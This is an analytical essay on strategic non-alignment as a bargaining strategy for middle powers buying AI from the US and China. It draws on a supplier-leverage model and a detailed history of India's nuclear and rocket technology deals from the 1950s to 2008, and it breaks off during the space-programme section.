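# Strategic non-alignment as a middle-power strategy in AI competition

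## Non-alignment, hedging and where bargaining leverage comes from

Non-alignment is the policy of dealing with two rival blocs while joining neither. India and a group of mostly newly independent states adopted it during the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, and founded the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961. A government outside both camps could ask either of them for steel plants, reactors, rockets or computers, as India did. Today most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the United States and China, so other governments again have two rival powers to buy from. Whether non-alignment can work for them depends on where a buyer's bargaining power comes from.

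### What the founders meant

Jawaharlal Nehru, who became India's first prime minister in 1947, announced the idea of non-alignment in a radio broadcast in September 1946. He proposed "to keep away from the power politics of groups aligned against one another" (quoted in Outlook India's *To Stand Apart Still*). He gave fuller reasons in April 1955 at Bandung, Indonesia, where about 27 Asian and African governments met. In his *Speech to Bandung Conference Political Committee* (1955), Nehru said that he belonged to neither bloc and would stay out of both whatever happened. He argued that India would lose its identity if it joined one, and that military pacts had made their members less safe by bringing the danger of atomic attack nearer. He also argued that war would follow if the two blocs ever divided the whole world between them, so every country that stayed out made war a little less likely.

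Nehru also had a financial reason for non-alignment. Ganguly (2021) writes in *India's Foreign Policy* that he worried about the cost of arms, since involvement with either bloc would pull resources away from economic development.

Non-alignment became a movement in September 1961, when 25 governments, including India, Yugoslavia, Egypt, Indonesia and Ghana, held a summit in Belgrade. Three months earlier, in Cairo, their delegates wrote down what counted as non-aligned so that they could decide whom to invite. Homer Jack's *Belgrade*, an account he wrote after attending the summit as an observer, reprints their five tests. A country had to follow an independent policy of coexistence and non-alignment, or show a trend towards one. It had to support movements for national independence. It could not belong to a multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of great power conflicts".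 It could have a bilateral military agreement with a great power, or belong to a regional defence pact, provided the purpose was not to take sides in such a conflict. It could host foreign bases on the same condition. The tests judged military ties by their purpose, so a government could sign a military agreement with a superpower and still be invited.

### Neutrality, hedging and strategic autonomy

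Outsiders often took non-alignment for neutrality, and the founders objected. Strict neutrality means staying out of other countries' wars, as Switzerland does. Nehru told the US Congress in 1949, in *Our foreign policy aimed at preserving world peace, freedoms*, that where freedom was under threat "we cannot be and shall not be neutral". In *Nehru on Nonalignment*, a 1956 speech in Washington, he called the policy "a positive and dynamic approach" and linked it to trade and friendly relations with all countries, including those whose policies India disliked. Jack reports that Sukarno of Indonesia and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana made the same objection at Belgrade, though Haile Selassie of Ethiopia conceded that they were all neutral in the Cold War.

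A state hedges by keeping useful ties with two rival powers so that it can survive a break with either. Hedging requires no doctrine or public refusal to take sides, and a state can do it from inside an alliance. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, yet *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) examines its room for manoeuvre over AI alongside that of Singapore and India. Tran describes hedging governments as delaying commitment to keep access to several technological ecosystems, because they cannot tell which will prevail and a wrong choice may be hard to reverse. Tran argues that outright non-alignment is harder to sustain now than in the Cold War, since trade, technology and finance tie most states to both powers.

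Strategic autonomy is the freedom to decide each question without deferring to a stronger partner. Non-alignment was one way of pursuing it in a world of two blocs, which ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. Ganguly quotes Inder Kumar Gujral, an Indian foreign minister and later prime minister, asking "who are you going to be nonaligned against?" CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, describes India's policy since then as first strategic autonomy and now "multi-alignment", which means cultivating many partnerships at once, including with Russia, China and the United States.

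### Principle or calculation

Scholars disagree on whether Indian non-alignment was a principle or a calculation. The historian Swapna Kona Nayudu argues that it was a principle. In *Swapna Kona Nayudu on Non-Alignment as Civil Disobedience and Nehru’s Blind Spots*, an interview about her 2025 book, Nayudu and Venkat discuss its roots in the thought of Gandhi and the poet Rabindranath Tagore, well before the Cold War. She likens the policy to civil disobedience because India took an active part in international society while denouncing its bloc system.

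Ganguly agrees that ideas drove the policy and considers the results mostly disastrous. Nehru held down military spending while evidence of a threat from China mounted, and in October 1962 China's army routed India's in a border war. But one of the motives Ganguly lists is saving money for development, a practical calculation that weakens the charge of pure idealism. Members of Nehru's own party also called for realism in foreign policy from the outset, according to a Rising Powers Initiative essay on the Constituent Assembly, which drafted India's constitution, but Nehru was dominant enough to brush them aside.

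Harshe (1990), in *India's Non-Alignment*, reads the same record as realpolitik, a strategy "to survive and negotiate". During the 1962 war India asked the United States for large-scale military aid, received it promptly and still did not join the Western camp. In August 1971, with a war against Pakistan approaching, India signed a twenty-year treaty with the Soviet Union. The treaty did not promise automatic military help, and in it Moscow endorsed India's non-alignment. Harshe lists what India obtained in the following years: two scientific satellites put into orbit, two million tons of wheat, an oil barter deal on good terms and 450 million dollars of credit to expand steelmaking. The Soviet Union wanted facilities for its Indian Ocean fleet at the port of Visakhapatnam but never got them. This is good evidence that India gave up little, but weaker evidence that non-alignment produced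 these gains, since Moscow also wanted a large friendly state on China's southern border.

Principle alone does not easily explain India's response to the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. India sided with Egypt against the British, French and Israeli attack over the Suez Canal, but it would not plainly condemn the Soviet invasion in the same weeks. Nayudu defends Nehru by arguing that he was trying to keep talking to both blocs, and that critics call this mediation when he talks to London but pandering when he talks to Moscow. In *Nehru's Non-Alignment* (The India Forum, 2025), a review of her book, Amit Julka thinks she gives too little weight to Kashmir, the territory that India and Pakistan both claim. India wanted Soviet support on Kashmir, and Moscow provided it by using its veto at the United Nations.

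Jack saw a similar tilt at Belgrade. On the eve of the summit, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests. About two-thirds of the leaders mentioned this in their speeches, yet the final declaration only asked all countries to observe a moratorium. Jack was sure that the conference would have been much blunter if the West had tested first. He also reported that Prince Sihanouk of Cambodia denied that the non-aligned meant to gain influence "by shamelessly exploiting the rivalry between the two nuclear blocs", and added that some exploitation was probably inevitable.

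The two readings are hard to separate, because refusing both blocs suited India's interests as well as its convictions. A government deciding whether to sell India a steel plant cared less about India's motive than about the possibility that India would go to the other side for it.

### Middle powers

Both sides courted India partly because of its size. A state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the leading powers is usually called a middle power. In AI, the term covers any such state other than the United States and China.

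There is no settled definition of a middle power. Harshe, writing about India, Brazil and South Africa in 1990, remarked that such states look developed beside poor countries and developing beside rich ones. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, list criteria that international relations scholars have used, including military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in multilateral bodies and how a state describes itself. These criteria give different answers for the same country. Writers on AI policy have often used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that usage because it leaves out states such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. They instead count any jurisdiction that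 has influence over how AI is used but is home to no frontier developer, which they define as a company that has trained a model above a set threshold of computation. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train their own models. Outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of July 2026, but a single large training run could move either country out of the group.

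The choice of definition matters for bargaining because a rich economy and a poor one may both lack a frontier developer, but they bring different things to a negotiation.

### A simple model of leverage

Suppose a buyer can get a technology from supplier A or supplier B. In this invented example, the buyer values A's offer at 100 before counting A's terms, and B's offer at 60 after counting B's terms. That 60 is the buyer's outside option, what it can still get if talks with A fail. A can therefore extract at most 40, in money or in conditions such as inspections, because at 41 the buyer would do better with B. If B improves its offer to 80, A's maximum falls to 20. The buyer is then 20 better off without having bought anything from B, as long as A believes it would.

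All this assumes that A keeps supplying. Suppose instead that A can stop once the buyer depends on it. The buyer has paid A its 20, trained its engineers on A's equipment and planned its factories around A's parts, and moving to B would now cost 50. Its fallback has fallen from 80 to 80 − 50 = 30, so A can demand up to 70 more to continue. At that price, the buyer ends with 10 whether it pays (100 − 20 − 70) or switches (80 − 50 − 20), instead of the 80 that competition between the suppliers had seemed to secure. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

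Even a one-in-four chance that A will do this lowers the contract's average value to the buyer to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5. A buyer that sees the danger will offer less at the start. Before payment, A's technology is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 30 = 82.5 to that buyer, and because B reliably offers 80, A can charge no more than 2.5. So the power to cut off supply also costs A money, unless A can convincingly promise not to use it or the buyer fails to see the danger.

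Four questions follow from the arithmetic.

1. Is there a comparable second supplier? B's offer need not match A's, but the closer it comes, the less A can ask. A buyer that can make a substitute at home has a second supplier of its own.
2. Do the suppliers compete or coordinate? If A and B agree to refuse the same sale, the buyer's fallback is doing without. If they agree on the same conditions, it can no longer escape A's by going to B.
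3. Can the supplier take delivered technology back? Engineers keep what they have learned, and a finished factory stays where it is. Fuel, spare parts and remote services can stop, and the buyer's loss then depends on what switching costs.
4. What does the buyer hold that the suppliers want? The 40 and the 20 are ceilings. If A gains 30 from the deal for its own reasons, such as a market, a military site or keeping B out, it would sooner give up 30 than lose the buyer. With B's offer at 80, the price can then settle anywhere between 20 paid to A and 30 paid by A.

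Ganguly's account of the 1980s shows how much a buyer's leverage depends on what it can offer a supplier, and how quickly that can lose value. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States relied on Pakistan to help drive Soviet forces out. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, secured aid packages of 3.2 billion dollars over five years and 4.02 billion over six. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan, the United States imposed sanctions over Pakistan's secret nuclear weapons programme and never delivered all of the second package. India had little that Washington wanted in that decade, so it relied more on the Soviet Union for arms and in return had to accept the occupation of Afghanistan without open protest.

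### Licences, supplier regimes and what AI buyers buy

Governments intervene in these bargains mainly through export licences, which permit firms to ship controlled goods or technology abroad. The exporting state publishes a list of what it controls, and a firm that wants to sell something on the list applies for a licence, naming the customer and the intended use. Officials then approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, which may forbid resale to a third country or limit the goods to civilian purposes. A government can also suspend a licence after granting it, which stops any remaining deliveries. Inspections and use limits that a supplier or an international agency attaches to a transfer are called safeguards. A supplier regime is an agreement among exporting states on what they will not sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear equipment and fuel, and the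 Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and their parts. Members agree on common lists and guidelines, but each issues licences under its own law. A regime therefore weakens a buyer's outside option only as far as its members follow it, and a capable supplier outside the regime can still sell.

Suppliers have different degrees of control over the chips, compute and models that AI buyers need. Export licensing can block new shipments of chips, the specialised processors on which AI runs. Chips already delivered keep working, though they age and need software support and eventually replacement. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, mostly large groups of advanced chips in data centres. A state can build its own or rent it, but the owner or the owner's government can cut off rented capacity. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, normally run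 on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can stop releasing new versions, and users still need compute, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

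## India's nuclear reactors and fuel, 1955 to 2008

India began buying nuclear technology in the mid-1950s, when several governments wanted to sell it and none had decided how to control it. India benefited considerably while the suppliers competed. After it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers cut India off or tightened their terms, so its history covers both parts of the bargaining model above, competition between suppliers and the hold-up that can follow.

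### CIRUS and the promise of peaceful use

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a scheme to help developing countries in the Commonwealth. The two governments signed an agreement in 1956, and the reactor started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay. It was called CIRUS, from "Canada-India Reactor" and "US", because the United States supplied its heavy water.

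Heavy water mattered because it allowed reactors to run on natural uranium, which India could mine. Reactors run on uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Many designs need uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235, which requires a very large and costly plant. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing hardly any, so a reactor filled with it can use uranium that has not been enriched. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. A chemical plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing, for use in new reactor fuel or a bomb.

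India promised Canada that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. Sarkar (2022) explains in *Ploughshares and Swords* that when Canada and India made their agreement, governments were still negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civil nuclear plants. The promise also did not bring inspectors to the plant that would separate the plutonium. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, bought designs for that plant in 1959 from Vitro International, whose parent company had worked on American weapons plants. Indian engineers built the plant, so no supplier's safeguards applied to it. Sarkar notes that the sale was legal and that nobody objected at the time.

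The word "peaceful" was also vague. From the late 1950s both superpowers explored using nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging underground storage, so a government could claim that an explosion was peaceful.

India got these easy terms partly because it had minerals that the nuclear powers wanted. Sarkar (2013), in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, describes a 1951 agreement in which France shared reactor research in return for priority access to Indian beryllium, a metal used in reactors and the arms industry. India had banned beryllium exports to everyone else. In 1954 Bhabha offered Britain a hundred tons of thorium nitrate while asking for help with a heavy-water reactor. India could also offer the prospect of larger orders. Sarkar writes that Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, hoped for "a broader collaboration" later, so he let India buy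 heavy water for another research reactor without the bilateral agreement that would have brought inspections.

In the talks that set up the IAEA, Bhabha then argued against safeguards. He said they would create "an infinite chain of control" over any country that asked for help, while countries that needed none would escape it. The French delegate, Bertrand Goldschmidt, took a similar position.

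### Why India chose the American offer at Tarapur

In October 1960 India invited bids for a nuclear power station at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay, and received seven from four countries. France offered reactors that ran on natural uranium and asked for no safeguards. India rejected the French bid, although it was the best by Bhabha's stated principles.

The French station cost too much. Indian officials put it at about 890 million rupees, against 607 million for the slightly larger station that the American firm General Electric proposed. India was also very short of foreign currency, and the French bid needed about a third more of it than the American one. The Planning Commission, which allocated government investment, had refused Bhabha's requests for more money. According to Sarkar, the American bid attracted Bhabha because it came with its own aid package, separate from the other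 aid India received.

The Agency for International Development (AID), the American foreign aid agency, lent the money. Its loan officer set out the terms in a letter included in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of hearings in the US Congress. Sarkar named the US Export-Import Bank as the lender in 2013, but named AID in her 2022 book. The confusion may have arisen because the Export-Import Bank was the usual lender for American reactor exports. By the end of 1974 it had lent for 42 nuclear power projects and AID had lent for one, according to *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), a review by GAO, the auditors of Congress.

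AID authorised a loan to India of up to 80 million dollars in June 1963, of which India borrowed 71.8 million. India had 40 years to repay, with no principal due for the first ten, and paid a yearly fee of three-quarters of one per cent. It had to repay in dollars and spend the whole loan in the United States. GAO's report gives the interest rate as 7½ per cent, which must be a mistake. At that rate, one year's interest on 71.8 million would have been 5.4 million dollars, but GAO also records that India had paid only 4.2 million in interest by the end of 1974, more than ten years after the first payment.

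These terms made the loan mostly a gift. Indian officials used an interest rate of 6 per cent to compare the bids. At that rate, if India repaid the principal in equal yearly instalments after the ten years of grace, the repayments were worth about 35 cents per dollar borrowed when the loan was made. On 71.8 million dollars, that is a saving of about 47 million. No condition that France waived was worth that much to a government short of foreign currency.

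Washington was generous because it expected China to test a nuclear bomb soon. John Kenneth Galbraith, the American ambassador in Delhi, wanted India to have a peaceful achievement to point to when that happened. American officials also worried that India would build a bomb, and reactors that needed enriched uranium would keep it dependent on American fuel. In September 1961 a senior State Department official even proposed helping India test a nuclear device before China did, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea.

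Bhabha used the French bid to win better terms, warning the Americans that delay might force India to make other arrangements. In April 1963 an official on the president's National Security Council staff noted that India would consider the French bid if the talks on safeguards failed, and suggested that Washington could fall back on inspections by the United States alone. India could not use the Soviet Union as leverage in the same way, because the State Department judged that the Soviets had trouble managing large reactor projects and would demand safeguards of their own. France was therefore India's only alternative supplier willing to sell without safeguards.

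The two governments signed the Tarapur agreement on 8 August 1963. The station would have two reactors with a combined output of 380 megawatts. The United States would sell India its enriched uranium for 25 years, up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agreement would last for 30. India accepted safeguards but limited them in several ways:

- They covered Tarapur and its fuel, and left the rest of India's programme alone.
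- American inspectors would come first. India could put off the handover to the IAEA until the station was running reliably at full power. The IAEA safeguards agreement came into force in January 1971.
- India could reprocess the used fuel at home, provided both governments agreed that safeguards would work there.
- India kept the plutonium it needed for peaceful uses, and the United States had first refusal on any surplus.

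India also agreed to run Tarapur only on enriched uranium supplied by the United States, a concession that later mattered more than the inspections did. Raymond Malley, AID's loan officer, told Congress that India would probably have to buy most of its spare parts in America until it could make them, and he agreed when a senator added that it would have to buy the fuel there too. India had obtained the station on excellent credit terms, but it now depended on a single fuel supplier for as long as the station ran.

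Around 1970, soon after Tarapur began selling power, members of parliament warned that a cut in fuel supplies could shut down the whole station. They urged the government to build a reserve of enriched uranium.

### The 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The CIRUS reactor had produced the plutonium, and the Trombay plant had separated it from the irradiated uranium. India reported a yield of 12 kilotons, a little below the Hiroshima bomb's. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" that would help it study mining and earth-moving.

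India's nuclear test did not clearly break a treaty. India had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which reserves nuclear weapons for the five states that had tested before 1967, and the test ban treaty it had signed allowed underground explosions. But India had promised its suppliers peaceful use, and it knew how they understood that promise. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sarkar, 2012) cites a note of November 1970 in which the United States told India that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful research. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning in 1971. India went ahead because it disagreed with their reading, and perhaps because it thought it could bear the consequences.

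Historians still argue about why India tested a bomb. *From Independence to the Bomb* (2000), a thesis from the US military's intelligence college, ranks purely military reasons behind economic and political ones. But China had tested its own bomb in 1964, and it is hard to believe that this had little to do with India's decision.

The four main suppliers reacted very differently.

Canada reacted most harshly to India's 1974 nuclear test, suspending nuclear cooperation within days and ending it in 1976. Canadian engineers had been helping to build a power station in Rajasthan. The first reactor there was already running, but India had to finish the second without them. India still had the Canadian design and based its later reactors on it.

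The United States was angry about the test in private but responded mildly in public. On the day of the test, the State Department told its mission in Vienna that India had broken the terms on which it had received the heavy water. Yet Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, set up a joint commission with India in October, and the following April he had his ambassador remind Delhi how restrained the American response had been. The United States continued to supply fuel for Tarapur after India gave assurances that it would use the fuel only in the station. Washington would have lost its inspections there if it had cut off the supply, and it had no evidence that India had misused anything from Tarapur.

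France's atomic energy commission sent the Indians a telegram congratulating them on the explosion, Sarkar found, while the foreign ministry began renegotiating its nuclear contracts to keep French technology out of any further explosions. The Indian ambassador in Paris advised his government to accept the strict French conditions. France was planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and he argued that if the rules for India were lax, Pakistan would get lax rules as well.

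The Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty of friendship with India three years earlier, avoided public criticism of India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1976 it agreed to sell India heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors, which Canada would no longer support, but it insisted on IAEA safeguards. India's new supplier set conditions no easier than an American or Canadian seller would have.

### The suppliers agree on rules

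Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting privately in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose founding Sarkar dates to 1974, the year of the Indian nuclear test that prompted it. The United States had commercial as well as moral reasons for wanting such a group. The US General Accounting Office warned in 1976 that more and more countries were entering the market, so controls would work only if suppliers applied them together.

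The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell listed nuclear goods only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them and promised not to use them for any explosion. The promise included "peaceful" explosions, which closed the gap India had used. The guidelines did not ban sales to India. A buyer could still open some plants to inspectors and keep others closed, as India did.

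The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. The act allowed American firms to export reactors and fuel to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if the state accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all of its peaceful nuclear plants, including those it built itself. Existing customers had about two years to comply.

For India, compliance would have meant opening CIRUS and the Trombay plant to inspectors and, in practice, giving up the option of a bomb. It refused, arguing that the United States could not use a new domestic law to rewrite a 1963 contract. The magazine Business India (1993) later also complained that Washington had applied the Act retroactively. India had a reasonable case, since it had kept its side of the Tarapur agreement, but Washington controlled the shipments and India had no court that could force delivery.

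### The fight over Tarapur's fuel

The question had to be decided in 1980 for two licences to ship about 38 tons of fuel. In May the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent American body that licenses nuclear exports, decided unanimously that it could not approve them under the Act. General Electric was also waiting for permission to send spare parts to Tarapur. It had applied in April 1979 and was still amending its application in May 1980, according to a letter in the NRC files.

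President Jimmy Carter overruled the commission in June. The Act allowed this unless both houses of Congress voted to stop him. In September the House of Representatives voted against the shipment by 298 to 98, but the Senate backed Carter by 48 to 46, and the sale went ahead.

Opponents thought that the first test of the new law should not end in an exception for the country that had provoked it. They argued that other countries would have no reason to accept full-scope safeguards if India could refuse them and still get fuel. Carter's side answered that a refusal would have the opposite of the law's intended effect, because India would say that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and that it was no longer bound by it either. India could then reprocess, without inspectors, the years of used American fuel at Tarapur, which contained plutonium. The Soviet Union had also just invaded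 Afghanistan, and Washington did not want to push India closer to Moscow.

In 1963 India had used the French bid to bargain. By 1980 its strongest leverage was fuel that the United States had already delivered and could not take back. The possibility that India would reprocess this fuel without American consent helped keep some new fuel coming. But doing so would have used up the leverage and ended any chance of further deliveries, so it could not make the United States a reliable supplier.

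When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi visited Washington in July 1982, the two governments settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply Tarapur's fuel in place of the United States. India and France concluded their own arrangement in November. The 1963 safeguards stayed in force, so inspections continued, and the United States did not have to grant an exception to its own law. France could supply the fuel only because the Suppliers Group's rules were still looser than the American ones and because the United States wanted it to.

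Spare parts remained a problem. According to Business India, the American embargo on them forced India to cut the output of each Tarapur reactor by nearly a quarter, from 210 megawatts to 160.

In 1992 the Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards its own condition of sale, and France began to require them as well. French deliveries ended when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993. China, then outside the group, sold India fuel for Tarapur in 1995. Russia supplied more in 2001, although other members objected that it was breaking the group's rules.

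### What isolation cost

Construction times are one measure of how much harder it was for India to build reactors with less foreign help. General Electric's contractors started work at Tarapur in October 1964, and the station was selling power five years later. The second Rajasthan reactor, which India had to finish without Canada, took about thirteen years, from 1968 to 1981. The cabinet approved the Madras power station in 1965, but its first reactor did not enter commercial service until 1984.

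The suppliers were responsible for only part of the delay. Madras was late well before the 1974 test because India lacked the foreign currency for it and the government insisted on making as many parts as possible at home. Indian industry had never made the pressure vessels and pumps it needed, so any policy of self-reliance would have caused some delay.

India used what it had learned to build a series of 220-megawatt reactors based on the Canadian design, and then enlarged the design. According to NS Energy, work on two larger reactors at Tarapur began in 2000. The first was feeding the grid in June 2005, and the other entered service in August 2006. Indian firms did the main construction and designed the steam generators. The project moved about as fast as General Electric had in the 1960s, although the new reactors were much larger.

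Fuel was the harder limit. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so India did not need to enrich it for them, but Indian ore is poor and the mines expanded slowly. By 2008 India had 17 reactors with a total capacity of about 4,100 megawatts, compared with the 10,000 it had planned in the 1980s to reach by 2000. The reactors were running at roughly half their capacity for lack of uranium, and nuclear power supplied only about 3 per cent of the country's electricity.

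The harm to India went beyond its power stations, as the United States limited sales of powerful computers to India because it feared helping the country build a bomb.

In May 1998 India tested five more devices and declared itself a nuclear weapon state. American law required sanctions, so Washington stopped most aid, military sales and government-backed credit, opposed World Bank loans for anything beyond basic needs, and put some 200 Indian organisations on a list that made it much harder to sell them sensitive goods. Japan froze new loans. The damage was modest and did not last. Washington began easing the measures within months and lifted most of them in September 2001. France and Russia imposed no sanctions. In June 1998 Russia signed an agreement to go ahead with two large reactors at Kudankulam, on India's southern tip, arguing that the deal dated from 1988 and was therefore exempt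 from the Suppliers Group's 1992 rule. The 1998 sanctions hurt India less than the decades-long nuclear embargo, which most suppliers had joined, because several important countries did not take part.

### The 2005–2008 agreement

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear trade with India. The plan took three years to complete and required a change in American law, an agreement between the two governments, new IAEA safeguards and the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

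India conceded the following:

- It separated its civil plants from its military ones. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards in stages up to 2014.
- It accepted wider inspection rights for the IAEA, known as an Additional Protocol.
- It repeated its voluntary promise not to test.
- It agreed to follow the export rules of the Suppliers Group and the missile regime, and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology.
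- It agreed to shut CIRUS, and did so in 2010.

India kept its weapons and its existing plutonium. Eight power reactors and its experimental fast reactors stayed closed to inspectors, and India would decide whether each future reactor was civil or military. It did not sign the NPT or accept any legal ban on testing.

India also bargained over its dependence on foreign fuel, the weakness that Tarapur had exposed. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve, much as the members of parliament had urged around 1970, and to bring other suppliers together if deliveries stopped. India wrote into its safeguards agreement that it might take "corrective measures", which it left undefined, if foreign fuel failed. These assurances are limited because American exports would normally stop if India conducted another nuclear test. The Hyde Act of 2006, the American law that opened the way,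 exempted cooperation with India from some of the usual requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* explains, but it kept this restriction.

The agreement nearly failed in Delhi. Left-wing parties in Parliament withdrew their support for Singh's coalition in July 2008 because they thought the agreement surrendered India's independence to Washington. Singh narrowly won a vote of confidence. On 6 September the 45 members of the Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the rule on full-scope safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until late in the talks, then gave way after heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement that repeated the promise not to test. The US Congress approved the agreement at the start of October.

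The United States had several reasons to change its policy. The old policy had failed at its main task, since India had the bomb and was not going to give it up. India had not passed weapons technology to anyone else, while the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American firms hoped for reactor orders. Above all, the Bush administration saw India as a growing economy and a useful counterweight to China. I give the reactor orders little weight, because they were too uncertain to justify a break with thirty years of American policy. The strategic motive better explains the scale of the concession.

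India was short of uranium for both its power stations and its weapons. Critics objected that imported fuel for the civil reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs, so the waiver could help the weapons programme even if India kept every promise. Supporters replied that India had enough uranium for the arsenal it wanted anyway, and that more inspected reactors were better than fewer. The critics were right that the waiver removed a constraint, but it is much harder to establish whether India has used the freed uranium for weapons, because the military plants are closed to inspectors.

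### Did patience pay?

On one reading, holding out worked for India. It refused the NPT in 1968 and full-scope safeguards in 1978, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its rules for India while India kept its weapons. No other state outside the treaty has received such a waiver. Signing in 1968 would have meant giving up the bomb, so an Indian government that considered the bomb essential could reasonably think the wait worthwhile. Sarkar writes that India took no steps towards building an arsenal between 1974 and the late 1980s. That restraint later helped India argue that it was a responsible exception.

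The other reading gives more weight to the lost decades. Goldschmidt, the Frenchman who had once sided with Bhabha against safeguards, wrote that the 1974 test had been "counterproductive for a country – at least in the short term". South Korea shows what India may have missed. It ratified the NPT in 1975, when the Export-Import Bank was considering a loan of about 79 million dollars for one of its power projects. Its first power reactor started commercial service in 1978, nine years after Tarapur. By 2008 it had 20 reactors and more than four times India's nuclear capacity. The comparison is not exact, because South Korea had an American alliance and gave up a weapons option that India wanted to keep. But it does suggest that India's nuclear policy left Indians with much less electricity than they could have had.

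The waiver is also weak evidence that holding out works in general. The suppliers gave way because by 2005 India had a large, fast-growing economy and nuclear weapons that nobody could remove, and because the United States, the strongest supplier, wanted India's help with China, not because India had waited long enough. A smaller state that had refused the same conditions for the same thirty years would probably still not have a waiver.

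Fortune (2016) reported that eight years after the waiver, India was still negotiating an American loan of 8 to 9 billion dollars for six Westinghouse reactors. India obtained uranium much sooner, buying it from France, Russia and Kazakhstan, and from 2015 also from Canada. It used much of this uranium in reactors that its own engineers had developed from the Canadian design.

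## India's rocket engines, 1963 to 2014

India launched its first space research rocket in November 1963, a few months after it signed the Tarapur agreement. Foreign suppliers kept helping India with rockets for longer than they did with reactors. In 1974, the year of India's nuclear test, a French company agreed to teach Indian engineers how to build a large rocket engine. No supplier seriously cut back its help until 1993, when Russia gave up part of a contract in return for American business.

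### Several suppliers at Thumba

Thumba is a fishing village on India's south-west coast, near the magnetic equator. A strong electric current flows about 100 kilometres above the magnetic equator, too high for balloons and too low for satellites to stay in orbit. Scientists therefore study it with sounding rockets, which carry instruments up for a few minutes and fall back. Few countries had land there. Vikram Sarabhai, the physicist who founded India's space programme, opened the site to foreign scientists who would bring equipment.

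NASA signed an agreement with India in October 1962. It provided nine Nike-Apache rockets, lent a launcher, a radar and a tracking station, and trained the first Indian crew in the United States. The first rocket to fly from Thumba was American and carried a French instrument that released sodium vapour to show the wind. *Instrumentation and Trip Report on Flight No's 14.79 UE through 14.82 UE*, by NASA's Modlin, describes four more launches in January 1964, when Indians were already running the tracking station NASA had lent. France gave India a radar, and the Soviet Union gave it a helicopter and a computer.

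Beyond the science, State Department officials hoped that cooperation would draw Indian scientists towards the United States and away from the Soviet Union. They also suspected that Homi Bhabha, who then oversaw space research as well as atomic energy, would use contacts on both sides to get what he wanted. He soon used the French bid for Tarapur in much the same way.

NASA's rules did not allow it to license India to make rockets, and even supplying them could be difficult. The US Navy had classified a small weather rocket called Arcas, which Pakistan could receive under an existing security agreement with Washington. India had no such agreement because it had stayed out of American alliances.

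France was willing to teach India to build rockets. In 1964 the firm Sud Aviation licensed India to make its Centaure, a two-stage rocket that could lift 30 kilograms to about 150 kilometres. India launched 81 Centaures by 1988 and imported only ten, according to the engineers' memoirs that Sharma collected in *India & France in Space* (2020). The licence also gave India a propellant plant, a workshop for rocket casings and experience in welding a high-strength steel that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), founded in 1969, later used in its satellite launchers.

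### Free launches

India could also choose who would launch its satellites. ISRO first designed a 100-kilogram satellite for the Scout, an American rocket (Jha 2020, *Aryabhata*). In 1971 the Indian ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviet Academy of Sciences would help instead. The Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Pegov, had one condition, that the satellite be heavier than China's first, launched in 1970 (AstrotalkUK, *India's Rise as a Space Power*, a review of a book by the Indian satellite engineer U. R. Rao). By then the Soviet Union and China were bitter rivals.

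ISRO and the Soviet academy signed an agreement in May 1972. Indira Gandhi told parliament that India would design and make the whole satellite, according to the *Written Answers* (1972) of the Lok Sabha, the lower house. But the Soviet Union supplied more than a rocket. *Indian Remote Sensing Satellite, IRS-1A* (Kasturirangan and Jayaraman, 2023) lists solar panels, a battery and tape recorders among the items Moscow supplied for the early satellites.

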